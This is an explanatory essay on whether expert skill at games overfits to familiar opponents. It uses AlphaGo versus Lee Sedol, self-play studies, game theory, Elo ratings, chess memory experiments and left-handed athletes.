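# Does Human Expertise Overfit to Human Opponents? Evidence from Contests Between People and Machines

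## What the hypothesis claims and how it can be tested

People become expert at games of skill mostly by playing other people. A chess master has played thousands of people and studied the games of many more, and has learned from them which threats deserve attention and which moves nobody tries. The overfitting hypothesis holds that skill acquired this way is partly skill at beating people, and that some of it stops working against an opponent that learned to play in a different way. The term comes from statistics and machine learning, where a model overfits when it fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on others. Machines that play games may overfit too. A program that learned from human games may have picked up human blind spots along with human skill, and a program that learned by playing itself may be good mainly at beating itself.

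No single paper sets all of this out, but the technologist Louis Rosenberg stated the part about people early and explicitly in *Are we destined to be out-played by A.I.?* (2016). He imagined an alien who lands in New York with a board for Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. The alien has spent years studying replays of human matches, while "we had no opportunity to get ready for playing aliens". The alien stood for AlphaGo, the program from Google's laboratory DeepMind that had beaten the Go master Lee Sedol four games to one a few months before. An earlier version of the argument, Futurism's *Reading Humanity*, called the match unfair.

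Rosenberg treats two separate arguments as one. The first is about the humans, who had practised only against each other. The second is about the machine, which had trained on 30 million moves by expert players and could predict a human's next move 57% of the time. In his view, it had therefore learned to play people rather than Go. The first argument could hold without the second, because people could be unprepared for a machine that had learned nothing specific about them. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, thought that AlphaGo probably had no model of humans at all, because its opponent in both its training games and its lookahead was another AlphaGo.

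Yudkowsky also had a different explanation for the defeat, which was that Lee had simply met a much better player. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so professionals who judged by visible territory may have seen an even board while Lee's chances were falling. This explanation still partly supports the overfitting hypothesis, since judging by visible territory works well enough against opponents who also care about it. Yudkowsky marked his piece as partly invalidated after AlphaGo lost the fourth game in a strange way. He guessed that there may be a wide range of machine play that is superhuman in part yet flawed enough for a person to exploit.

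People who faced or watched AlphaGo gave testimony for both readings. Fan Hui, the European champion, lost five straight games to it and compared it to a wall. Heaven (2016), in *Cleverness isn’t everything for a gaming artificial intelligence*, reports his explanation that humans sometimes make very big mistakes and the program does not, which describes a stronger player. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) collected reactions that fit the other reading, describing the games AlphaGo played against itself as "alien" and "Go from an alternate dimension".

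So a loss to a strange opponent can have two causes. One is a *strength gap*, which means the opponent is better against everyone. The other is an *unfamiliarity effect*, which means the player loses more than the strength gap predicts because the opponent's play lies outside the player's *opponent pool*. That pool is the set of opponents the player, human or machine, has learned against. An *alien strategy* is a way of playing that is rare or absent in that pool, whether a person or a computer uses it, so a computer's play is not always alien.

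### Three claims about fit

The hypothesis claims that human players have fitted their skill to human opponents, that systems trained on human games inherit that fit, and that systems trained against themselves become fitted to themselves. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

Overfitting in a game is easiest to see with programs. *Automatically Reinforcing a Game AI* (2016) describes a developer who keeps every change that raises the win rate against program X. The resulting program may be excellent against X but poor against program Y. Moving from X to Y is a *distribution shift*, the machine-learning term for a change between the situations a learner trained on and those it meets later. The shift hurts only a player who learned to rely on something that was true of the old opponents but is false of the new one.

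*Imitation learning* means training a system to predict the moves recorded in human games. Such a system could inherit humans' fit to human opponents, because its training counts the human move as correct and gives it no practice in positions that humans never reach. *Bad Habits* (2023), a paper on reinforcement learning (training by reward), cites experiments in which agents that learned passively from other agents' data tended to do badly, because some combinations of situation and action were scarce in that data. These experiments show that the mechanism is real, but not how much it weakens a system trained on millions of expert games.

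The measurements are better for *self-play*, which means training a system on games against copies or earlier versions of itself. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents together in small grid worlds, repeated the training with only the random seed changed, and then paired agents from different runs. This closely resembles self-play, though the two agents in a pair were separate learners rather than copies. In laser tag, where agents score by hitting each other with a beam, the mixed pairs earned 34.2% less reward than the original pairs on one map and 71.7% less on the worst. The loss was only 0.3% in a game of gathering apples and 2.2% in a game of finding a route, which the researchers attribute to neither game requiring much coordination.

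*PillagerBench* (2025) shows the same contrast within a single language-model agent that plays the video game Minecraft. After practicing against a copy of itself, the agent went from 8 points behind other opponents to 1.8 behind in a scenario where the opponent's strategy hardly matters. In a scenario where the opponent's strategy matters a great deal, it went from 3 points ahead to 5.2 behind.

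This kind of damage can go unnoticed during training. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), a self-play agent won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, but only 21.6% after 4,000 more episodes of training. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout because the two were adapting to each other at the same pace. One small game proves little about Go, but it shows why a player's record within its own pool cannot reveal this failure, whether the pool consists of programs or human professionals.

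Training against a fixed opponent can produce narrower skill than self-play. In *MARSHAL* (2025), language models trained against fixed expert opponents overfit more than those trained by self-play. In the card game Big 2, training against the learner's current self beat training against one fixed strategy, even when the final test was against that same strategy. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) suggests this may be because a fixed opponent keeps steering play into the same part of the game.

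The standard remedies widen the pool of opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that plain self-play can cycle, as the agent forgets how to beat its own earlier versions. Fictitious self-play therefore trains against a uniform mixture of all of them. A prioritised form picks the harder ones more often, for instance with a weight of (1 − x)^p, where x is the learner's win rate against that version and a larger p concentrates training on the hardest. If a wide range of opponents is what matters, human experts start with an advantage over a lone self-taught program because many people with different temperaments play Go, although these people also read the same books.

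### What an equilibrium strategy protects against

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the problem. Suppose a population plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The best strategy against this population is to always play paper, which earns an average of 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 a game. But the same strategy loses every game against a newcomer who always plays scissors.

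| Strategy | Average against the population | Against the newcomer | Against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | −0.1 | +1 | −1 |
| Always paper | +0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| Each a third of the time, at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The local expert, who plays paper, loses every game to the newcomer, even though the newcomer is a bad player by local standards and would lose 0.2 a game against the population at large. A strength gap cannot explain that result. The expert's choice to specialise was still reasonable, because it scores 0.3 a game more than playing at random as long as no stranger turns up.

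Choosing each move at random with equal probability is the *equilibrium strategy* of this game, which means that no player gains by being the only one to deviate from it. In a *two-player zero-sum game*, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, point out that a player who uses an equilibrium strategy in such a game cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided the rules favour neither side or the players take turns in the favoured position.

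Let x and y be the two players' equilibrium strategies and u(x, y) the first player's average payoff, so that the second player's payoff is −u(x, y). By the definition of equilibrium, the second player gains nothing by switching from y to any other strategy z, so −u(x, z) is at most −u(x, y). Reversing the signs gives u(x, z) at least u(x, y), which means the first player does at least as well against z as against y. This holds however unfamiliar z is, because z can be any strategy.

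In real contests, this guarantee is limited in two ways. It sets a minimum average result but doesn't ensure winning, as the random player's results in the table show. It also applies only to exact equilibrium strategies, which nobody has for a game the size of Go. *Exploitability* measures how much a strategy loses, relative to an equilibrium strategy, against the opponent best suited to beat it. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, while uniform random play has an exploitability of 0. By this standard, *Territory Paint Wars* is probably wrong to describe its two co-adapted agents as having reached an equilibrium. If the game is zero-sum and even-sided, and most of the games that the agent failed to win against the random opponent were losses, the agent was far from an equilibrium.

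A computer can calculate exploitability exactly for small games, but nobody can calculate it for a human professional, because that would require a complete description of what the professional would do in every position. Much of human skill also consists of deliberately departing from the equilibrium to exploit an opponent's habits, and Brown and Sandholm point out that doing so makes the player exploitable too.

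With more than two players, the guarantee no longer holds. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives an example in which one player can defend or relax, and two others can attack either each other or the first. If the two attack each other while the first relaxes, no player gains by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if both attack the relaxed player instead, each gains the value of one successful attack and the relaxed player loses twice that value, despite still following an equilibrium strategy. The link between one opponent's gain and the first player's loss fails because a change that benefits neither opponent alone can benefit both when they make it together.

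Shared interests break it in another way. Suppose two players each score 1 if they choose the same action, a or b, and 0 if they differ. Both choosing a is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing b. If one agent learns a in self-play and another learns b, each has found a perfect strategy, but they score 0 together. These actions are *conventions*, ways to coordinate that work only if the other players follow them too. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) found this problem in agents that had always trained with the same partners and could not cooperate with a new one. It is hard to call either player the weaker one in such a case.

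### Ratings, and what they leave out

To say that a player lost by more than the strength gap predicts, one needs a prediction. The usual source is the Elo system, developed for chess, which gives every player one number. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, more of them if the result was a surprise. For a player with a rating lead of d points,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

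where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. A 200-point lead predicts about 0.76. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates language models at chess, has Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,647.7 and GPT-6 Astra at 1,436.6, and on the usual scale that lead of 211 points predicts a score of about 0.77. Those ratings put the weakest of 39 models at zero, so they have no bearing on how either system would fare against a person with the same number.

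A player with a 200-point rating lead is expected to score about 0.76. If that player scores only 0.40 over a long match against a stranger, the shortfall of 0.36 may be an unfamiliarity effect. It may also come from *intransitivity*, where A usually beats B and B usually beats C, yet C usually beats A. One rating per player cannot represent this pattern. Suppose the favorite in each pairing wins 76% of the time. If A and C never play each other, the ratings will put A 400 points above C, which predicts that A would score 0.91 against C, when A would actually score 0.24. If instead A and B never play each other, the ratings will put B 400 points above A, even though A would beat B 76% of the time.

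Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that when head-to-head results don't fit a single scale, at least two schedules of play always lead to different final ratings. A rating then depends partly on who has played whom. Elo can also misrank players in a game without cycles. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, construct a three-player example in which the player who narrowly beats both others ranks below one who narrowly loses to him but beats the third by a wide margin. They place real games on a spectrum from fully transitive to fully cyclic, with the strategy video game StarCraft II well away from the transitive end.

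### Four tests

A poor result against a new opponent may come from a strength gap, lasting intransitivity between playing styles, or unfamiliarity. Four tests help distinguish these causes.

The clearest evidence comes from an opponent who plays strangely and is generally weaker, but still beats the expert. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports on a Go program that beats KataGo, a very strong program, yet ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level, over more than 2,300 public games. The program is an *adversarial policy*, a player trained only to beat one fixed opponent. Such a win proves that a weakness exists, but not how often an ordinary opponent with an unfamiliar style would find it by chance. When the strange opponent is also stronger, as AlphaGo was, we can learn very little from the result alone.

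One test is whether the loss shrinks quickly with exposure. General strength at Go takes years to build, but learning to answer one odd plan may take an evening. If an expert recovers against an unfamiliar opponent within a few dozen games but does no better against familiar ones, unfamiliarity is the natural explanation. If the expert does better against both, they may just have improved. If the cause is lasting intransitivity, the expert should not recover this way without changing style. A program that has stopped learning has to be retrained to benefit from exposure, and if it stays beatable afterward, it may have a deeper fault than a gap in its experience.

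The positions in which experts make errors can also help distinguish unfamiliarity from weaker play. Unfamiliarity should produce bad moves mainly in positions that were rare in the expert's past games, while a player who is merely weaker should also make them in ordinary positions. But rare positions may also be harder, so a fair comparison needs a second player of similar strength who knows them well, or at least an independent measure of difficulty. It also needs a way to identify bad moves, usually a strong program, but that program learned from its own pool of opponents and may misjudge positions that were rare in its training.

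The remaining test is whether the result depends on which style is in the majority. In the rock-paper-scissors population, paper is the best choice until newcomers who always play scissors make up one sixth of the players. Beyond that point rock earns more, though no player's ability has changed. The effect is sharper in games where conventions matter. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) describes a majority-vote game with a population split 49 to 51 between two options. Every version of self-play tried had a significant chance of settling on the 49% option, and so losing on average. A difference in strength should roughly survive a change in the mix of players. If an agent wins when most players share its style but loses as soon as that style is in the minority, most of its apparent skill came from matching the majority.

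## Experts facing unfamiliar human opponents

Researchers can study unfamiliarity without a machine, which avoids the strength gap that made Lee Sedol's defeat hard to interpret. A chess player can face positions from an opening they never play, and a fencer can face a left-hander who is no better than the right-handers at the same club. If either does worse than usual, a stronger opponent can't be the reason. Most of the chess evidence comes from memory tests and set problems rather than games, while the evidence from sport includes real competition.

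### What chess players remember

In the best-known experiment in this field, reported in *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested one master, one good amateur and one beginner. Each player looked at a board for five seconds and then rebuilt the position from memory. On middle-game positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

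Their explanation was that a master remembers familiar groups of four or five pieces, called *chunks*, rather than single pieces. Short-term memory holds only about five items, but for a master each item can be a whole chunk. A random board contains few chunks.

Stronger players also remember random boards slightly better than weaker ones, although textbooks went on to cite Chase and Simon's experiment as showing that the advantage disappears entirely. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments in which players saw random boards for ten seconds or less. The strongest group remembered more than the weakest in 12 of them, which would happen by chance about twice in a thousand times. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment. Most of the others were too small to detect the difference individually.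 It was about one piece for every 400 rating points, compared with about five on real positions, so shuffling the board removed roughly four fifths of the experts' advantage.

Gobet and Simon attribute the remaining fifth to chance, since they think a strong player knows so many chunks that a few will turn up even on a random board. In their computer simulation, a program that had learned more chunks remembered random boards better. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined studies from many fields and again found a moderate overall link between expertise and memory for random material. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* gives the correlations as 0.42 for games and 0.30 for sports, though the sports figure was not statistically significant.

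However, random positions are a poor substitute for positions from games against an unfamiliar opponent. Someone who plays strangely still defends their own pieces and attacks the other side's, so their games keep much of the structure that shuffling destroys. The experiment also can't distinguish patterns that come from human habits from those that come from chess itself, because any good player, human or not, would produce some of the same groups of pieces.

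The master in Chase and Simon's study complained about some of the real positions, which looked "unreasonable" to him or came from the middle of an exchange. On a second set of calmer positions, his accuracy rose from 62% to 81%. But the amateur and the beginner also improved, by 15 percentage points each, so most of his gain probably came from the positions being easier.

### Playing outside one's own openings

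Chess players specialise in openings, the established sequences of first moves that shape the middle of the game. Positions from openings outside a player's speciality are a fairer test than random boards, because they are still ordinary chess. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009) asked experts of similar general strength but with different specialities to remember positions and solve problems from inside and outside their speciality. Inside it, they performed about as well as players one standard deviation stronger, or about 200 chess rating points. The effect on whole-game results is probably smaller, since the opening matters less as the game goes on.

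Outside their speciality, the experts also considered more moves and looked less far ahead along each one than they did within it. They seem to have fallen back on general methods when they lacked specific knowledge, and those methods worked less well.

This is good evidence that expert skill is fitted to the positions an expert has met. It is weaker evidence that the skill is fitted to human opponents in particular, because people had played all of these openings. The experts could have found the missing knowledge in books and databases, but they had chosen to study something else.

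### When a familiar solution hides a better one

Experts may also miss a good move that they are able to find. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung effect*, from a German word for a mental set. It occurs when a method that works stops people from noticing a better one. In experiments that Abraham Luchins began in 1942, people solved five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all by the same long method. Then 64% of them failed a puzzle that needed a shorter method, compared with 5% of those who had skipped the first five.

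Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, looked for the effect in 34 strong chess players. They showed each player a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was the smothered mate, a famous five-move pattern that players learn early. The other took three moves and was less familiar. They asked the players to find the shortest win and gave them unlimited time.

| Level | Players | Found the three-move mate |
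|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 6 | 100% |
| International master | 6 | 50% |
| Master | 11 | 18% |
| Candidate master | 11 | 0% |

The researchers then moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Everyone who had missed the shorter mate now found it, so they already had the necessary knowledge.

To measure the loss, the researchers gave the altered position to 24 weaker players. With the distraction, the international masters had done about as well as players three standard deviations below them did without it. The comparison was not very informative for the candidate masters, because they and the weakest group both scored zero. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which 36 other experts had five minutes to find the best move in each of four positions, a more natural instruction. The top group found 92% of the best moves, the masters 69% and the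 candidate masters 35%. Groups of weaker players, each again about three standard deviations (600 rating points) below the corresponding experts, scored 91%, 66% and 47% without the distraction.

Twelve experts who had seen both solutions to the first problem guessed that 74% of masters would find the shorter mate, but only 18% did. All the players in that experiment noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something better, but most gave up within about ten seconds. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, used eye movements to explain why such searches fail. A player's first idea keeps drawing their attention to the parts of the board that fit it, even while they believe they are considering alternatives.

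A loss of 600 points would be enormous in a game, but these experiments don't show that an unfamiliar opponent would cause one. The researchers chose positions that contained a trap, and every expert solved the problem when they included an easier position. The smothered mate also wins, so a player who chose it in a real game would still have won, two moves later.

The results also count against a simple version of the overfitting hypothesis. Grandmasters were the hardest players to trap, but they should have been the easiest if experts became more rigid as they practised. Grandmasters may have met the rarer patterns more often, so the researchers tried to reduce this difference in a third experiment with 12 specialists in a single line of play. The players first saw a position where a standard plan worked, then one where a small detail ruled it out. In the last position the detail was still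 there, but another change had made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan in that position, and none of the seven other players did. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that the best players do more than retrieve what they have seen.

### Why left-handers win at fencing

About one person in ten is left-handed, but the share is much higher among top fencers and table tennis players. The usual explanation is *negative frequency dependence*, meaning that a trait gives a bigger advantage when it is rare. Athletes practise mostly against right-handers, so they learn to predict right-handers' movements more accurately than left-handers'.

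Being left-handed does not make it easier to predict another left-hander, according to the careers site Academic Positions, which drew on an interview with the sports scientist Florian Loffing. So suppose that facing a left-hander puts any opponent at a disadvantage of e per match, and that left-handers make up a share p of the players. A left-hander gains e against right-handers and nothing against other left-handers, for an average of (1 − p)e. A right-hander loses e against left-handers, for an average of −pe. The difference between the two averages is e, whatever the value of p. Rarity therefore helps left-handers only because opponents get less practice against them, which keeps e high, and e should shrink as left-handers become more common.

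Several experiments support the first step in this argument. *Performance Advantages of Left-Handed Cricket Batting Talent* reviews studies in which people predicted actions such as tennis serves, volleyball serves and soccer kicks better when the player used the right hand or foot than the left. *Accuracy of Outcome Anticipation, But Not Gaze Behavior, Differs* found that handball goalkeepers' accuracy depended on which hand the thrower used, although they looked in the same places for both. This suggests that the difficulty lies in interpreting the movement.

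If left-handers have an advantage because their opponents find them harder to predict, that advantage should be greatest when there is little time to watch the ball. *Left-handedness and time pressure in elite interactive ball games* (Loffing, 2017) compared six ball sports. In baseball, a batter has about 400 milliseconds from the pitch, according to the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), while a squash player has about 1,400 milliseconds between one player's stroke and the other's. The share of left-handers in the elite rankings rose from 8.7% in the sport with the least time pressure to 30.4% in the sport with the most. Top players in the fast sports (baseball, cricket and table tennis) were 2.6 times as likely to be left-handed as those in the slow ones. Rarity alone evidently does not explain this difference, since left-handers are also rare in squash and badminton.

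*Prevalence of left-handers and their role in antagonistic sports* (Simon, Loffing and Frasnelli, 2025) extended this work to about 15,000 athletes who reached the top 300 of a world ranking between 2004 and 2023. Its data partly overlap with those of Loffing's earlier studies, so it is not an independent replication.

| Group | Left-handed women | Left-handed men |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 9.5% | 11.6% |
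| Foil fencing | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| Épée fencing | 16.5% | 21.0% |
| Sabre fencing | 12.4% | 12.9% |
| Table tennis | 15.6% | 23.7% |
| Tennis | 9.9% | 12.4% |
| Badminton | 7.7% | 12.2% |

The contrast between table tennis and the slower racket sports fits Loffing's account. Sabre doesn't fit it well, because it is also fast but men's sabre has hardly more left-handers than the general population. Simon and colleagues suggest that differences in weapons, target areas and movements may explain this.

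Evidence from scoring rates is mixed. In handball, *Who Shoots Better* (2025) found that left-handed players scored on a higher percentage of their shots, but right-handers shot from further away. *Is Left-Handedness Associated With Greater Success From the 7-Meter Line* (2024) looked at penalties, which players take from a fixed distance, and found that left-handed men were overrepresented among world-class penalty takers but no more successful than right-handed ones. This doesn't rule out an advantage, because if coaches choose whoever scores most often, they will keep adding left-handers until the last one chosen is no better than the right-handed alternative.

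### Are left-handers simply better?

The rival explanation is that left-handers have an inborn advantage, which would make this a strength gap. The right half of the brain controls the left hand and handles much of our judgment of space and movement, so left-handers may save time by not having to pass signals between the two halves. They may also gain from a lifetime of using both hands in a world built for right-handers.

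If left-handers had an inborn advantage in aiming or coordination, it should show up in sports without a direct opponent, such as darts and javelin. Studies of these sports have found about the same share of left-handers as in the general population. Simon and colleagues reply that these studies did not look separately at the highest ranks, where an advantage might be visible.

They also argue for an inborn advantage. In several of the sports they studied, left-handers were more common near the top of the rankings than lower down. Yet the best athletes meet left-handers more often and prepare for them more carefully. At the 2024 Olympics, 10 of the 12 teams that won medals in foil and épée included at least one left-hander, whom teammates could practise against. If unfamiliarity alone explained the advantage, they argue, it should be smaller at the top.

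This argument is weaker than it looks, because the share of left-handers would rise at higher ranks even if their advantage stayed constant. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and being left-handed adds 0.35 standard deviations to performance at every level. Left-handers would then be about 2.4 times as likely as right-handers to reach the standard of the best 1% of right-handers, and about 3.1 times as likely to reach that of the best 0.1%.

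Changes over time are more informative. Simon and colleagues cite an analysis of men's tennis from 1973 to 2011 in which left-handers were more common in the top ranks at the start of the period but not consistently later. An inborn advantage should not fade like this, but one based on unfamiliarity could, as professionals studied their opponents more thoroughly. Tennis also changed in other ways, so the evidence isn't conclusive, but together with the results from darts and javelin it makes unfamiliarity the better explanation for most of the left-handers' advantage.

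### How much unfamiliarity costs

The studies use different scales, but their effects can be roughly compared in standard deviations of skill. Chess experts lose about one standard deviation when they solve problems outside their own openings. The effect of left-handedness is probably smaller. In men's foil, the sport with the highest share of left-handers in the 2025 data, left-handers are about 2.8 times as likely as right-handers to reach the top 300. If that list represents the best 0.1% to 1% of fencers, an advantage of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations would explain the difference. If left-handers also have an inborn advantage or take up fencing more often, unfamiliarity accounts for even less. Chess experts lost three standard deviations in the fixation experiments, but those positions were built to mislead, so the loss is closer to what a skilled adversary might cause than to what an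 ordinary unfamiliar opponent would.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that experts perform between a third of a standard deviation and one full standard deviation worse against an unfamiliar human style. The drop may be larger against a machine, because the styles in these studies were not very different from what the experts were used to. Left-handed fencers learn from the same coaches as everyone else, and the chess positions all came from human play.

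A loss of this size matters most between equal players. In chess, a loss of one standard deviation would cut a player's expected score against an equal from 0.50 to 0.24. But a candidate master rated 2,100 should score 0.97 against an average club player rated 1,500, and would still score 0.91 after the same loss. Bilalić and colleagues describe similar results from bridge experiments by Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg, in which people played a modified version of the game against a computer. Deep changes to the rules disrupted the experts more than the novices, but the experts still played better.

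## AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero: Go learned with and without human games

AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, was a much stranger opponent than a left-handed fencer, even though it first learned by copying human games. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which trained without any human games. Comparing the two helps show whether a machine picks up human blind spots from human games, and how well it plays without learning from those games.

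In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling its last *liberty* (an empty point next to the group). A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players may not recreate an earlier board position, and the game ends when both pass. Under the Chinese rules that DeepMind used, players score one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point they surround. White gets an extra 7.5 points, called *komi*, to make up for moving second.

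### How AlphaGo learned

A Go game lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal options at each move, so there are roughly 10^360 possible games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how AlphaGo searched a tiny part of these possibilities, using neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions.

DeepMind first trained a *policy network*, which gives every legal move a probability, to imitate strong human players. It used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between such players on an internet server. Training raised the probability of whatever move the human had played, good or bad. The most accurate version predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the standard version, but it was so slow that AlphaGo won only 5% of its games with it against the standard version.

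A copy of the policy network then played about 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself, which DeepMind picked at random to keep the network from overfitting to its current version. Training made the copy's moves more probable when it won and less probable when it lost. The trained copy beat the original network, which imitated human moves, in more than 80% of their games, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points.

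DeepMind then trained a *value network* to predict the winner from a position. When trained on human games, it overfitted in the ordinary statistical sense. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share a result, so the network memorised results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on its training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind solved this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, which brought the errors to 0.226 and 0.234. In each game, the human-imitating network played both sides up to a random point, the program made one random legal move, and the reinforced network finished the game. The value network therefore learned who wins when AlphaGo's own policy plays both sides, mostly from positions reached through human-style play.

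AlphaGo combines these networks in a *tree search*. It runs many simulations, each of which starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches the edge of the tree built so far. AlphaGo scores the position there by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game. A fast policy, also trained on human games, chooses the playout moves. AlphaGo then uses the score to update the running average of every move on the path. After all the simulations, it plays the move they tried most often.

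AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it won all five formal games against Fan Hui, but he won two of the five informal games, which were played with less thinking time.

AlphaGo's search can take its suggested moves from either policy network. AlphaGo was stronger with the network that imitated humans than with the one trained by reinforcement learning, even though the imitating network was the weaker player on its own. Silver and colleagues wrote that this was "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best move. They did not measure this diversity, but the explanation makes sense. People disagree about what to play, so a network that imitates many of them has to spread its probability over several moves, which gives the search alternatives to compare.

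Human games therefore supplied AlphaGo's candidate moves as well as narrowing its play. AlphaGo learned to judge positions from self-play, since its value network worked better when trained on the reinforced network's games than on the imitating network's. When DeepMind replaced the policy network, which suggested the candidate moves, with a much simpler method, AlphaGo's rating fell from 2,890 to 2,077 in a tournament with five seconds per move.

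### How the prior steers the search

The probability that the policy network gives a move before any lookahead is the move's *policy prior*. At each position in a simulation, AlphaGo follows the move a with the highest total of Q(a) + u(a). Q(a) is the move's average score so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and u(a) is a bonus:

u(a) = c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Here P(a) is the prior, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, N is the number that have tried any move from this position, and c is a constant that DeepMind set to 5. The bonus starts large for moves with a high prior and shrinks as more simulations try them.

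Suppose all moves look equally good, so that only the bonus matters. The search then keeps picking the move with the largest P(a) / (1 + N(a)), so the number of visits to each move becomes roughly proportional to its prior. In 10,000 simulations, a move with a prior of 0.3 gets about 3,000 visits, and a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 gets at most about one.

If a move looks worse than the best one by a gap g, the search returns to it only while the bonus covers the gap. Its visits then level off near

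N(a) ≈ c × P(a) × √N / g.

With a gap of 0.1, or 5 percentage points of winning chance, and 100 million simulations, a move with a prior of 0.25 gets about 125,000 visits and one with a prior of 1 in 10,000 gets about 50. AlphaGo didn't extend its tree beyond a move until about 40 simulations had tried it, so 50 visits leave little chance of correcting a wrong initial evaluation. The prior never rules out a move, but a move with a low prior is searched much further only if its early evaluations are good.

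These figures are rough because AlphaGo rescaled the priors before using them, with a "temperature" of 0.67. Silver and colleagues write this temperature as an exponent. If it is used that way, a prior of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 480 before normalisation, the step that makes the probabilities add up to one. Under the usual definition of temperature, the same prior becomes about 1 in 930,000.

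### Two unlikely moves

Expectations before the match with Lee Sedol were mixed. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, experts had found errors in AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui, and Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary-general of the International Go Federation, gave the two sides equal chances. AlphaGo won 4–1. The score is weak evidence about the size of the gap in strength, since an equally strong player would win at least four games out of five 19% of the time.

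The match is famous for AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2 and Lee's move 78 in game 4. Google estimated the chance of a human playing each move at 1 in 10,000. The estimate presumably came from the policy network, because players hardly ever reach the same middle-game position twice, which rules out a direct count.

Move 37 was a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone) played further from the edge than usual. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then took it off again, thinking the move had been relayed wrongly. Quartz reported that some observers thought the move was a glitch in the program. Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply.

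AlphaGo played the move despite its very low human-trained prior, so the prior didn't confine AlphaGo to human ideas. The search can overcome a low prior most easily when choosing AlphaGo's next move, because every simulation starts from the current position. Far fewer simulations pass through any one position deeper in the tree, so the search may never explore an unlikely move there enough to reveal its value.

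Google DeepMind describes move 37 as pivotal and says that it upended centuries of traditional wisdom. Stronger programs since then have rated it as less exceptional. A recent network from KataGo, which learned mainly through self-play, gives the move a prior of about 25%, which makes it an ordinary candidate. KataGo's evaluation of the game hardly changes after the move, other moves were about as good, and Lee answered it well. Professionals did have a gap in the moves they considered, but this example doesn't show that the gap did much harm to their play.

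Lee played move 78 when AlphaGo was well ahead, wedging a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the middle of the board. The Chinese commentator Gu Li called it "God's move". AlphaGo replied badly, then made a series of moves so poor that even near-beginners could see something was wrong. It recovered some ground in the endgame but resigned.

### Did the human prior lose game 4?

AlphaGo seems to have inherited a human blind spot for move 78. Its policy network had learned that almost nobody would play there, so the search would have spent few simulations on the move while AlphaGo was choosing the moves that led up to it. The program described in 2016 also searched during its opponent's turns, but more computing time would not necessarily have helped. The move's prior probability was so low that even a slightly pessimistic first evaluation would have kept the search from exploring it much further.

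But AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, after Lee had played move 78. The prior for that move no longer mattered, and AlphaGo had time to think about the position. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said during the game that the program's estimated chance of winning stayed high until around move 87. So AlphaGo also misjudged positions that were actually on the board.

The human prior could still be responsible if the best replies and follow-ups were also moves that people rarely play. If a winning line needs three moves with a prior of 1 in 100 each, and nothing else distinguishes them, only about one simulation in a million will follow it. This explanation would be convincing if the later moves were known to be rare in human play, but the 1 in 10,000 figure covers only move 78.

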